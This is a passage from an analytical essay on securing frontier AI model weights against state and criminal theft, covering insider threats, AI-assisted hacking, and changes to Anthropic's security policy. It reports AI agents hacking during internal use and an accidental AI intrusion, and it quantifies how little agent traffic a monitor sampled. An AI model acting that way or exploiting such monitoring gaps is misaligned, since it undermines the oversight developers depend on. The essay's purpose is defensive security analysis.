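The public record leaves out many early successes by defenders as well as many complete successes by attackers, so there is also some bias in the other direction. A company that stops an intruder at the first alert has little reason to publish anything, while a breach affecting nine federal agencies leads to hearings and reports. Defenders may have stopped many unreported attacks by criminals and standard state operations (OC4), but for top-tier operations (OC5) the missing attacker successes probably matter more, since so few of these operations become public.

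Evidence from attackers avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a defender noticing the attack. Joyce's talk and the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked starting in 2013 both show the agency hunting for network administrators' passwords. Such evidence is old and comes mostly from one country, but it suggests that undiscovered operations also used easy routes when they could.

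### Recorders, recruits and former intelligence officers

A state that can't get in over the network may use insiders instead. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found it around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television, and OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but he has not been convicted.

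The allegations describe a noisy operation. Cameras recorded the engineer near a room he was not authorized to use. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the engineer had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the location of executives. Investigators say he returned on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They say security staff found a second recorder that day in a bag he had left unattended.

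The link to a government is less clear. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors described frequent contact between the engineer and a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. A Saudi military official paid for the flight on which the engineer's wife and son left the country after his arrest. Prosecutors have not said what he wanted the recordings for. His lawyers say he had booked the family's original tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

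A recorder can't copy weights, but recorded conversations among executives could help a thief learn which model is worth stealing and who has access to it. The quick discovery is encouraging, but it isn't clear from the public accounts why staff looked behind the television, so outsiders can't tell whether a routine sweep worked or someone got lucky. The selection problem applies here too, since a better-hidden recorder would not have led to a court case.

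AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

Developers are now hiring people who know how intelligence services recruit. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Huxiu, 2026) cites figures from the labour data company Revelio Labs showing that such hiring at OpenAI rose from nine to 22 in a year. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for insider-risk investigators with three years' experience. It now advertises a senior post that requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance, with a base salary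 of up to $500,000.

Both companies have also changed how staff work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tented areas. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence community to watch its own staff. Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that people had applied for its jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

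These teams can make recruitment noisier. A former intelligence officer can teach employees to recognise and report a first approach, such as a generous consulting offer or a new friend interested in their work. Investigators can also compare door records, searches and log-ins that look harmless on their own. This is slower than buying security keys but much faster than building a new data centre.

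But hiring figures don't measure how well the teams perform. Anthropic's 56 hires over three years make a small team compared with a top-tier operation. An intelligence service that has already placed an employee may not need to contact that person again until the theft. It can also threaten an engineer's relatives abroad, where no employer can monitor the conversation. Quick measures are more likely to expose an amateur or a hasty recruit than a patient one.

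### Whether exposure deters a state

Past exposures have seldom stopped a state for long. Google publicly accused attackers in China of breaking into its systems in January 2010. Investigators have since linked the group responsible to the 2011 theft of log-in secrets from the security company RSA and to the 2023 Microsoft email theft. Security researchers had been tracking the group for more than 20 years by 2023.

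The American response to SolarWinds was more forceful. In April 2021 the government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. In January 2024 Microsoft announced that the same service had been reading its senior staff's email. The intruders had guessed the password of an old test account that lacked two-step log-in, and the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that they also reached source code and internal systems. Sanctions had not deterred the service, but two-step log-in, a basic quick measure, would have closed the route it used.

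The response to Salt Typhoon has not had an obvious effect either. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Chinese company connected with the group in January 2025, and seven months later the allied agencies described the campaign as ongoing.

The best evidence that pressure can work comes from an earlier dispute over commercial secrets. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in 2015, under threat of sanctions, President Xi Jinping of China agreed that neither country would steal trade secrets to benefit its businesses. FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014. It attributed the drop partly to American pressure and partly to a reorganisation of China's armed forces. It also found the remaining operations more focused, which fits the sceptics' claim that services under pressure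 become more selective. The restraint did not last, and by November 2018 Joyce was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement.

Exposure can make a group's next operation easier to detect even if it doesn't deter the government behind it. SecurityWeek's *NSA’s Rob Joyce Explains ‘Sand and Friction’ Security Strategy* describes Joyce's later name for this approach. He wanted governments to publish attackers' tools and disrupt their servers so that they couldn't keep trying without consequence. The Microsoft case offers some support, since the company believes an earlier disruption forced Storm-0558 to use less sophisticated equipment in 2023, which investigators could identify more easily once they knew of the intrusion. An AI developer can contribute by sharing what it finds, but only a government or a very large technology company can expose and disrupt attackers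 on a useful scale.

The risk of exposure also affects how widely an intelligence service uses its best methods. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox but entered only those of 22 organisations and 503 individuals. Microsoft thinks the group was weighing the information it wanted against the chance of being caught. This restraint protected many possible victims, but not the Secretary of Commerce or the ambassador to China, whose mail was worth the risk. The developer of the most capable model is also a target worth that risk.

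Exposure also harms an attacker who steals weights less than one who reads email. Storm-0558 lost access to its targets' future messages when Microsoft invalidated the stolen key. A state that has already copied a complete model loses only its tools and its way back in, and keeps the model. Since diplomatic penalties have been modest, forcing a noisier attack protects the weights mainly when someone detects it before the copying ends. A developer should therefore prioritize alerts that staff can act on within hours over evidence that would help a government name the thief a year later.

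## How AI-assisted hacking changes the contest

Quick measures close the easy routes, which pushes attackers towards zero-days and skilled operators. Much of the case for these measures depends on few groups outside the leading intelligence services having enough of either. If AI models can find flaws, turn them into working attacks and run an intrusion, a group that SL3 stops in 2026 may get through the same defences in 2027. Defenders can use the same models, so the effect on quick measures depends on which side gains more from them.

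### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To attack software, someone has to find a flaw and build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to do both. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software.

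Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Most of the tests measure how well a model builds exploits, and Epoch AI considered the jump in that skill real.

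The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked networking program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in this work were raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws were serious.

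Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) argued that the new models followed the existing trend and should have surprised nobody. He relied mainly on a programming test and on earlier discoveries of flaws, while the jump Epoch AI reported was in exploits, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem. The difference also matters little to a developer planning a year ahead, because even if Mythos Preview was seven months early, an ordinary rate of progress would have produced its equal by about November 2026.

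None of these tests closely resembles an attack on a leading AI developer. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Senator Warner's account

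At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the AI model Mythos had got into nearly all of the US government's classified systems within hours. These systems are among the best-protected networks in the country. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports a more limited version, which an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

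Shashank Joshi, the journalist whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, later said reading it literally would be a mistake. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, Joshi thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions. An outsider would also first have to get into the networks, whereas the testers were probing their own side's, and nobody has published how much access they started with.

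If Warner's account is even roughly right, it suggests that a network with strong outer barriers can be weak inside. That weakness would matter most against an insider. The account can't show that Mythos would let a foreign service reach a developer's weights.

More than 100 security experts wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right, keeping one model away from attackers achieves less, because other models can do similar work.

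### Who runs AI-led intrusions

Criminals and spies already use models weaker than Mythos. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the hacking cases involved its Mythos-class models. Anthropic concluded that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between well-resourced state operations and individuals.

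One group in China's Hunan province, which included two undergraduates, had AI agents searching for flaws around the clock. One of its projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in one month. Espionage groups favour these devices, which offer one of the quieter ways into a network. The group's actual break-ins were less impressive, as it concentrated its hands-on work on victims inside China and gained some of its access through weak or stolen passwords.

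A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to recognise its malware, then rebuild the malware until they no longer did, so being noticed set the operation back less. Anthropic linked the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the group behind the SolarWinds campaign. Rebuilding malware in this way weakens defences that depend on recognising a known tool, but it does much less against a cap on outgoing data or an alarm about an unfamiliar device on an employee's account.

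Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, needed about three hours in one case to turn a single stolen developer credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems. They stole more than a terabyte of data from another victim, an amount comparable to a set of model weights. A security team that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop a theft this fast, unless an egress limit slowed the copying.

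Another criminal, a Russian speaker, stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. This is the closest case on record to a mid-tier, AI-assisted attempt on a leading developer's restricted models, and it supports the case for quick measures. But it is only one case, the account comes from the developer itself, and the attacker wanted to use the model, which is easier than copying its weights.

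Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only attackers who use Claude. A top intelligence service would probably prefer a model that no American company can monitor. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems and compromised at least 85 accounts over four days. The attackers had built their tool from two open-source frameworks, and investigators couldn't determine which model it ran on. A Taiwanese security firm also reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after turning to DeepSeek and other open models.

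Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse and found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They differed in how well they organised AI agents into a complete operation (orchestration). A standard state operation (OC4) should already be good at this, but a capable criminal can learn it too.

AI is therefore narrowing the gap between elite and mid-tier attackers mainly in work done on a computer. Many of the attack routes RAND lists depend on physical access or human sources, and a language model can't plant a device in a data centre or spend two years befriending an engineer. A crime syndicate with an excellent model still lacks a government's officers, cover identities and protection. A top-tier operation (OC5) has all of these and can also use the models.

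### The break-in at OpenAI

The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI shows how quickly a better model can change what a small team can do. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes how three researchers combined a flaw in image-handling software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum with another in the system that lets people use one account to log in to several services. Together, the flaws gave them control of an employee's account and, through it, access to an internal code repository. The break-in took less than 72 hours.

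The researchers found the first flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 but could not build a reliable exploit with it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the same researchers used it to build a working exploit against the same defences overnight.

The researchers in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) did not come close to obtaining a copy of the model, although the article described their target as ChatGPT. They proved they had access by proposing a harmless change to the code and deliberately avoided sensitive information, so nobody knows how much further they could have gone. An intruder who reads internal code may learn how a company's defences work and where to look next, but would still need to get past the controls on the protected servers to copy weights.

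The chain also depended on employees having logged in to a public forum with accounts that led to internal systems. A developer can separate the forum from those systems quickly and without new hardware. OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward and fixed its own flaw about 14 hours after Hacktron reported it, but a spy would not have reported it.

### When zero-days become cheap

Exploits have been expensive to buy, as RAND's example of $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser suggests. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that a Hacktron researcher spent about $2,283 and 20 hours of his time building an attack on the software underlying Chrome. The two prices aren't comparable, because he attacked an outdated copy with many known flaws that later versions fix. Still, the cost of turning a flaw into an exploit seems to be falling fast, at least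 for an expert.

In the earlier invented example, closing the log-in route stopped a crime syndicate with $1 million, because a chain of zero-days cost $40 million. If AI cuts the price of the chain to $800,000, the syndicate can afford it and becomes a threat again. The state's expected gain from the same chain rises only from $3.46 billion to $3.50 billion, because the price was never an obstacle for the state.

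Cheap zero-days therefore most weaken the strongest claim for quick measures, which is that they stop criminals and less capable spies. A state intelligence service that can replace a lost zero-day within weeks also loses less when one is exposed, so it has less reason to save them for exceptional targets. It can also give its ordinary teams tools that only its best team used to have, which weakens the argument that a state must ration its elite operations.

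The chance of a theft rises with both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success. Twenty independent operations, each with a one in twenty chance of success, give a 64 per cent chance of at least one theft. If AI lets the attackers double the number of operations, that rises to 87 per cent. If it also doubles each operation's chance of success, the total passes 98 per cent. Real attempts on one developer are not independent, since a good defence may stop all of them in the same way, but more and better attempts would still raise the risk.

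Sceptics can therefore argue that quick measures are a wasting asset. Supporters can answer that the calculation holds the defender still.

### What defenders can add within months

According to Meserole, defenders can use the same models to search a company's software for flaws, write and test repairs, and sort through security alerts that staff have no time to read. Software companies in Glasswing have tried searching for flaws this way on a large scale. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of testing its defences in under three weeks, and that Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

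AI could make some slow security measures quick. RAND wanted a developer at SL4 to have a security team that could find zero-days itself. Such people are scarce, and a company might once have needed years to recruit enough of them. A developer with a strong model and a few experts may now be able to start this work within months. Models could also help companies study detailed logs, which few did before the 2023 theft of government email.

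AI can't shorten the wait for secure chips, a new building or a security clearance, and it may also give attackers another way to break in. Meserole warned that an AI agent becomes especially risky when it has access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. An agent that examines logs meets the first two conditions by design, since it reads private data and an intruder can write text into a log. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies stole the first keys by feeding malicious instructions to a vendor's automated testing system. A developer should therefore keep its defensive agents from sending data out or changing the controls that protect the weights.

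AI-assisted attacks can also be faster. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes an accidental intrusion by AI models that took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks. Against an attacker that fast, an AI that notices something and waits for a person to wake up may be little better than an ordinary alert.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A flaw that a defender has found but not fixed still leaves the system open. In November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of the flaws it had found in open-source software, with only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Two months earlier, Garrity had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Between the two counts, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings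 and recorded 15 more fixes.

Comparing fixes with all findings makes the repair rate look worse than it is. Only 7,349 of the findings had reached the public record in any detail. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that besides the 217 fixed flaws, Anthropic had sent 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the flaws known to have reached someone who could repair them were fixed, compared with 0.6 per cent of all findings. Both rates are low. Many maintainers are volunteers, and even a wrong report takes time to check. The maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

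Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may find and quietly repair flaws in their own products without the repairs appearing in Anthropic's record. Large companies also have paid staff for this work. The low count of recorded repairs is therefore good evidence of a bottleneck in open-source software, but poor evidence about Glasswing as a whole.

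Other defenders are working on the bottleneck. Red Hat's Lightwell project had repaired 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October (Poireault, 2026), nearly twice Glasswing's recorded total but still a small number compared with the findings.

By early November 2026, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 of the flaws in the public catalogue, about 0.5 per cent of those published so far that year. VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited, though spies may exploit a flaw without being noticed.

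Defenders may have very little time to act once a flaw becomes public. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers exploited five new flaws in decoy copies of a medical records program within 24 hours of each flaw's entry in the public catalogue. A developer that takes a week to install updates would be exposed to criminals as well as states for most of that week.

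How much the repairs help depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software protecting a developer's weights has 50 exploitable flaws and an attacker's model has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one.

| Flaws fixed first | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 99% |
| Half | 25 | 93% |
| 90 per cent | 5 | 41% |
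| 98 per cent | 1 | 10% |

Fixing half the flaws barely lowers the attacker's chance of finding one, because most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. If a better model doubles the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one of five remaining flaws rises from 41 to 67 per cent. This hurts a developer that depends on thousands of open-source components and on maintainers who are months behind. A developer that runs very little software on the servers that hold its weights is better placed, because it starts with fewer flaws and may be able to repair nearly all of them.

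### Which quick measures hold up

If attackers gain more from AI than defenders do, the measures that weaken most will be those that rely on making software attacks difficult, such as approved-program lists and tools that detect known malware. A hardware security key still defeats a fake log-in page, but it protects less if an intruder can easily attack the system behind the real page. Measures that limit what an intruder can do after entry should stay effective longer. Hacking skill can't speed up copying through a working egress limit, although a thief can still shrink the file or attack the software that enforces the limit.

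Security specialists gave similar advice after Warner's statement. In IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), they recommended that organisations separate their networks more strictly, isolate sensitive systems and improve detection now, while planning upgrades that take longer.

Quick measures gain value, even against a state, if defenders repair flaws before attackers can use them. Supporters of these measures have been counting on usable flaws being scarce, and they would be if an intelligence service had to search for weeks to find one in a small, well-examined system. The leading AI developers are unusually well placed to make flaws scarce, because they can use a new model to search their own systems before anyone outside has it. That head start lasts only until a rival releases an equally good model or a state builds one, so a developer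 has to repeat the search with each new model and repair the flaws it finds before releasing the model.

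## Whether partial security creates false confidence

A developer that has tightened its log-ins and capped its outgoing traffic may train a model it would otherwise have held back, because its managers believe that foreign spies can no longer reach it. These quick measures could then leave the world worse off even if each works as designed.

### What the objection has to show

False confidence is a belief that protection is stronger than it is, which leads someone to take a risk they would otherwise avoid. The objection to quick measures therefore holds only if three things are true. First, someone believes the measures protect the weights against states. Second, that belief leads them to train or deploy a more dangerous model, postpone the slow measures, or decline government help. Third, the resulting harm exceeds the harm the measures prevent.

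Whether it does depends on how much the measures achieve. Suppose they lower the chance of theft from p₀ to p₁. Let b be the chance that false confidence leads the developer to build a more dangerous model, and let k be the harm from the theft of that model, as a multiple of the harm from the theft of the current one. The measures do more harm than good if

b(k – 1) > p₀/p₁ – 1

In the table, k is 3 and all the figures are invented.

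| Operations counted | p₀ | p₁ | Measures backfire if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier only (OC5) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Standard only (OC4) | 0.30 | 0.06 | Never |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.24 | 54% |

Even a small chance of misplaced trust outweighs the benefit if only top-tier operations matter, but if standard operations matter too, the developer would have to be more likely than not to make that mistake. The objection is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks quick measures do little and lesser thefts hardly count. The formula does not account for the fact that a more dangerous model would also attract more determined thieves, which favours the objection.

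Postponing the slow measures could be a worse mistake. If they would cut the yearly chance of a top-tier theft from 0.18 to 0.05, delaying them by a year would add 13 percentage points of risk. The quick measures remove only 2 points a year against the same attackers, so the delay would cancel more than six years of that benefit. Against both kinds of operation together, the quick measures remove 26 points a year, so the delay would cancel six months of benefit.

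### Who would have to believe it

Employees who handle the weights are hard to fool about security, because they can ask themselves how they would steal the weights. Some of their colleagues can also learn where the gaps are. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. A researcher outside that group may know only that logging in has become more tedious, and infer that the company is now secure.

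Executives make the most important decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report and see the caveats that the public does not. But they also want to release the next model, which gives them a motive to accept weak evidence that its weights are safe.

Governments are more likely to rely on labels. Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) covers fewer attackers than RAND's SL3. A minister who hears that a company has reached "level three" may not know which scale the speaker means, and might conclude that the company needs no help. Intelligence agencies should be harder to mislead, since they know what they can do to foreign companies. Ministers also have less excuse for this mistake now that the December 2026 ratings have put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3.

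The public may well overrate a developer's security, but few people outside companies and governments make decisions that depend on it. The public's overconfidence matters mainly if it reduces pressure on politicians to require better security.

### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has published each version of its policy since 2023, and Anthropic (2026) explains the changes, with dates.

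| Version | State attackers | Insiders | If protection falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Theft should cost them significant expense | Stricter insider programme | Pause training or delay release |
| October 2024 | Covered only if they use broad, untargeted methods | Covered, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights |
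| May 2025 | No change | Covered only if they can't get access to systems that process weights | No change |
| February 2026 | Protection becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | Protection against those with the most access becomes a recommendation too | Delay only under certain competitive conditions |

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) wanted to ensure that states could not steal the weights "without significant expense", but gave no figure. To most organisations $100 million would be significant, yet it is a tenth of what RAND allows for a top-tier operation. A reader could reasonably have concluded that states faced some obstacle, but not how large it was.

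Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced that aim with a list of attackers. It newly excluded targeted state programmes, and also left out about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That makes sense for a model whose main danger is helping a novice make a weapon, because a large state already has weapons experts. It makes less sense if the worry is that a rival state could use the model to speed up its own AI research, or that the state's copy could leak to others.

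The 2024 policy dealt with that worry separately. Anthropic expected to need protection against states if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made ASL-3 security enough for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's work, and required protection against states only for one that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

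The change to the insider rule, which Anthropic called a "minor revision", took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated the standard and released Claude Opus 4. The old wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so it covered an engineer with access to the weights who stole them for money. The new wording excluded that engineer too.

Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, changed its purpose. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued,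 the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has also said that the old commitments misdirected some of the company's effort.

Anthropic now includes protection against states in its recommendations for the industry. For AI that could double the pace of research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even groups backed by "top-tier states" could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It says this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. But SL4 is not meant to stop top-tier operations, so the recommendation could create false confidence.

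The company had made a vague promise about states, but by its August 2026 risk report it explicitly admitted that neither it nor any other frontier developer could keep out states with new chains of zero-day exploits.

### The dispute over compliance

Within days of the May 2025 change, critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could request access to systems that process weights, and that these employees might include much of the technical staff. They also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against attackers who were still in scope, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Safeguards that aren't required to stop a malicious engineer may also fail to stop a criminal using that engineer's log-in.

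The timing led some of them to suspect that Anthropic had not met its own standard before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it, and a company that already met that standard would have had little reason to relax it a week before release. There are also innocent explanations, such as temporary protections that were too expensive to keep or a late review that found a problem, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

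A second dispute concerned the companies that host the weights. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka argued that weights can be no more secure than the data centres that hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Such a team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get physical access to machines running Claude if senior executives supported it, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop the team.

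Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud. Karnofsky instead answered that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. He counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access to weights. Habryka read the policy as covering anyone with access to the machines, which he thought could mean 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partners had such access, but said that even after asking around he was not sure why the definition was worded as it was. He still believed Anthropic met its standard.

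A cloud provider's executives seem unlikely to risk prison and the loss of their largest customers to steal a model. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of the provider's data centre staff, and the definition matters just as much in that case. Whoever was right about compliance, knowledgeable people who read the policy closely disagreed greatly about how many potential thieves it excluded.

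### What the changes imply

The 2025 policy's opening summary said that the standard was meant to stop non-state attackers, which counts against any charge that Anthropic deceived people about states. Even a hurried reader should have understood that a determined state might get through. The policy was less clear about insiders, because Anthropic put their exclusion in a footnote while the main text listed "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covered.

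The events of May 2025 are the best available evidence that a judgement about security can change a decision. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to restrict deployment and further training if it couldn't show that it met the security standard. Redefining what met the standard could therefore determine whether a model went on sale. The old wording might not have delayed Opus 4, however, because the policy allowed interim measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network.

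Version 3 weakens the objection, because a developer whose decisions no longer depend on a security standard can proceed without believing that it is secure. Anthropic now publishes its doubts about its defences and continues to train stronger models, mainly because it expects competitors to do so anyway. This is a good reason to worry that developers will build dangerous models behind inadequate defences, but the cause is competition rather than false confidence, so removing the quick measures would not make the company more cautious.

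There is little sign that quick measures have displaced slow ones either. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had started its long-term security research projects, and it began its push on quick measures the same month. The limited progress it had reported by August could mean that the urgent work took people away from the long-term work, or that such research is slow. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic has turned down government help because it felt secure.

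The changing exclusions do support a related worry that developers adjust their targets to what they can achieve. Each of the main revisions narrowed what Anthropic promised to do about states or insiders. A company may have good reasons for such changes, and Anthropic wrote the 2023 version before RAND published its study. The October 2024 revision came seven months before Anthropic needed to meet the standard and included a reason outsiders could assess. But the insider revision came eight days before, which makes it much harder to distinguish from a change made just to meet the standard.

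The blogger thezvi expects this to continue. If a model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, he thinks the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He doesn't regard the policies as empty, because he also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model that falls just short of a threshold. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic partly addresses the concern about modified thresholds by saying it will strive not to make its safety goals less ambitious simply because it has failed to achieve them. This is an intention, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has kept to it.

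### When the company itself is mistaken

Executives can also believe something false without anyone misleading them. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests blocked nothing in traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people had this access, and only the contractors' own employers had vetted them. The Next Web reported the scale in the title of its article, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, which removed evidence of the fault.

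Anthropic searched the conversations it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. But it had published a risk report in February 2026, during those eleven months, and later raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Its leaders had thought a protection was in place when it was missing for a large group of users. Controls on model weights could fail in the same way, for example if an egress limit did not apply to one overlooked data centre.

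An outside review suggests that public readers are also prone to this mistake. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had written about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. After seeing examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

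The review concerned misalignment, not theft, and monitoring of AI agents can be poor even where intruder detection is good. The review is still useful evidence about how readers form their beliefs. When METR compared the two versions, the public one gave too favorable a picture, although a public document can also leave out strengths.

Published details can help readers avoid false confidence. Anthropic disclosed that one of its monitors examined 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions by its most common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. According to ai.rud.is, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 per cent. A reader who was told only that the company monitored its agents would not have known that most of this traffic went unexamined.

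### Security theatre and risk compensation

Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He doesn't think it is always bad. In a 2007 essay he gave the example of electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns to prevent kidnapping. Such kidnappings are extremely rare, so the bracelets mainly bring parents' fear closer to the real risk. Security theatre becomes harmful when people already feel safer than they are, because it makes them more overconfident.

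Quick measures such as security keys often stop criminals, but they could create false confidence if someone presented them as a defence against a top-tier operation.

Researchers in other fields have tested whether people take more risks when they have more protection, an effect called risk compensation. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the safety devices that the law required in cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that more dangerous driving had offset virtually all of this benefit, partly through more pedestrian deaths.

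Later work on seat belts was more favourable. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states and found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more careless. However, the belts saved fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had estimated.

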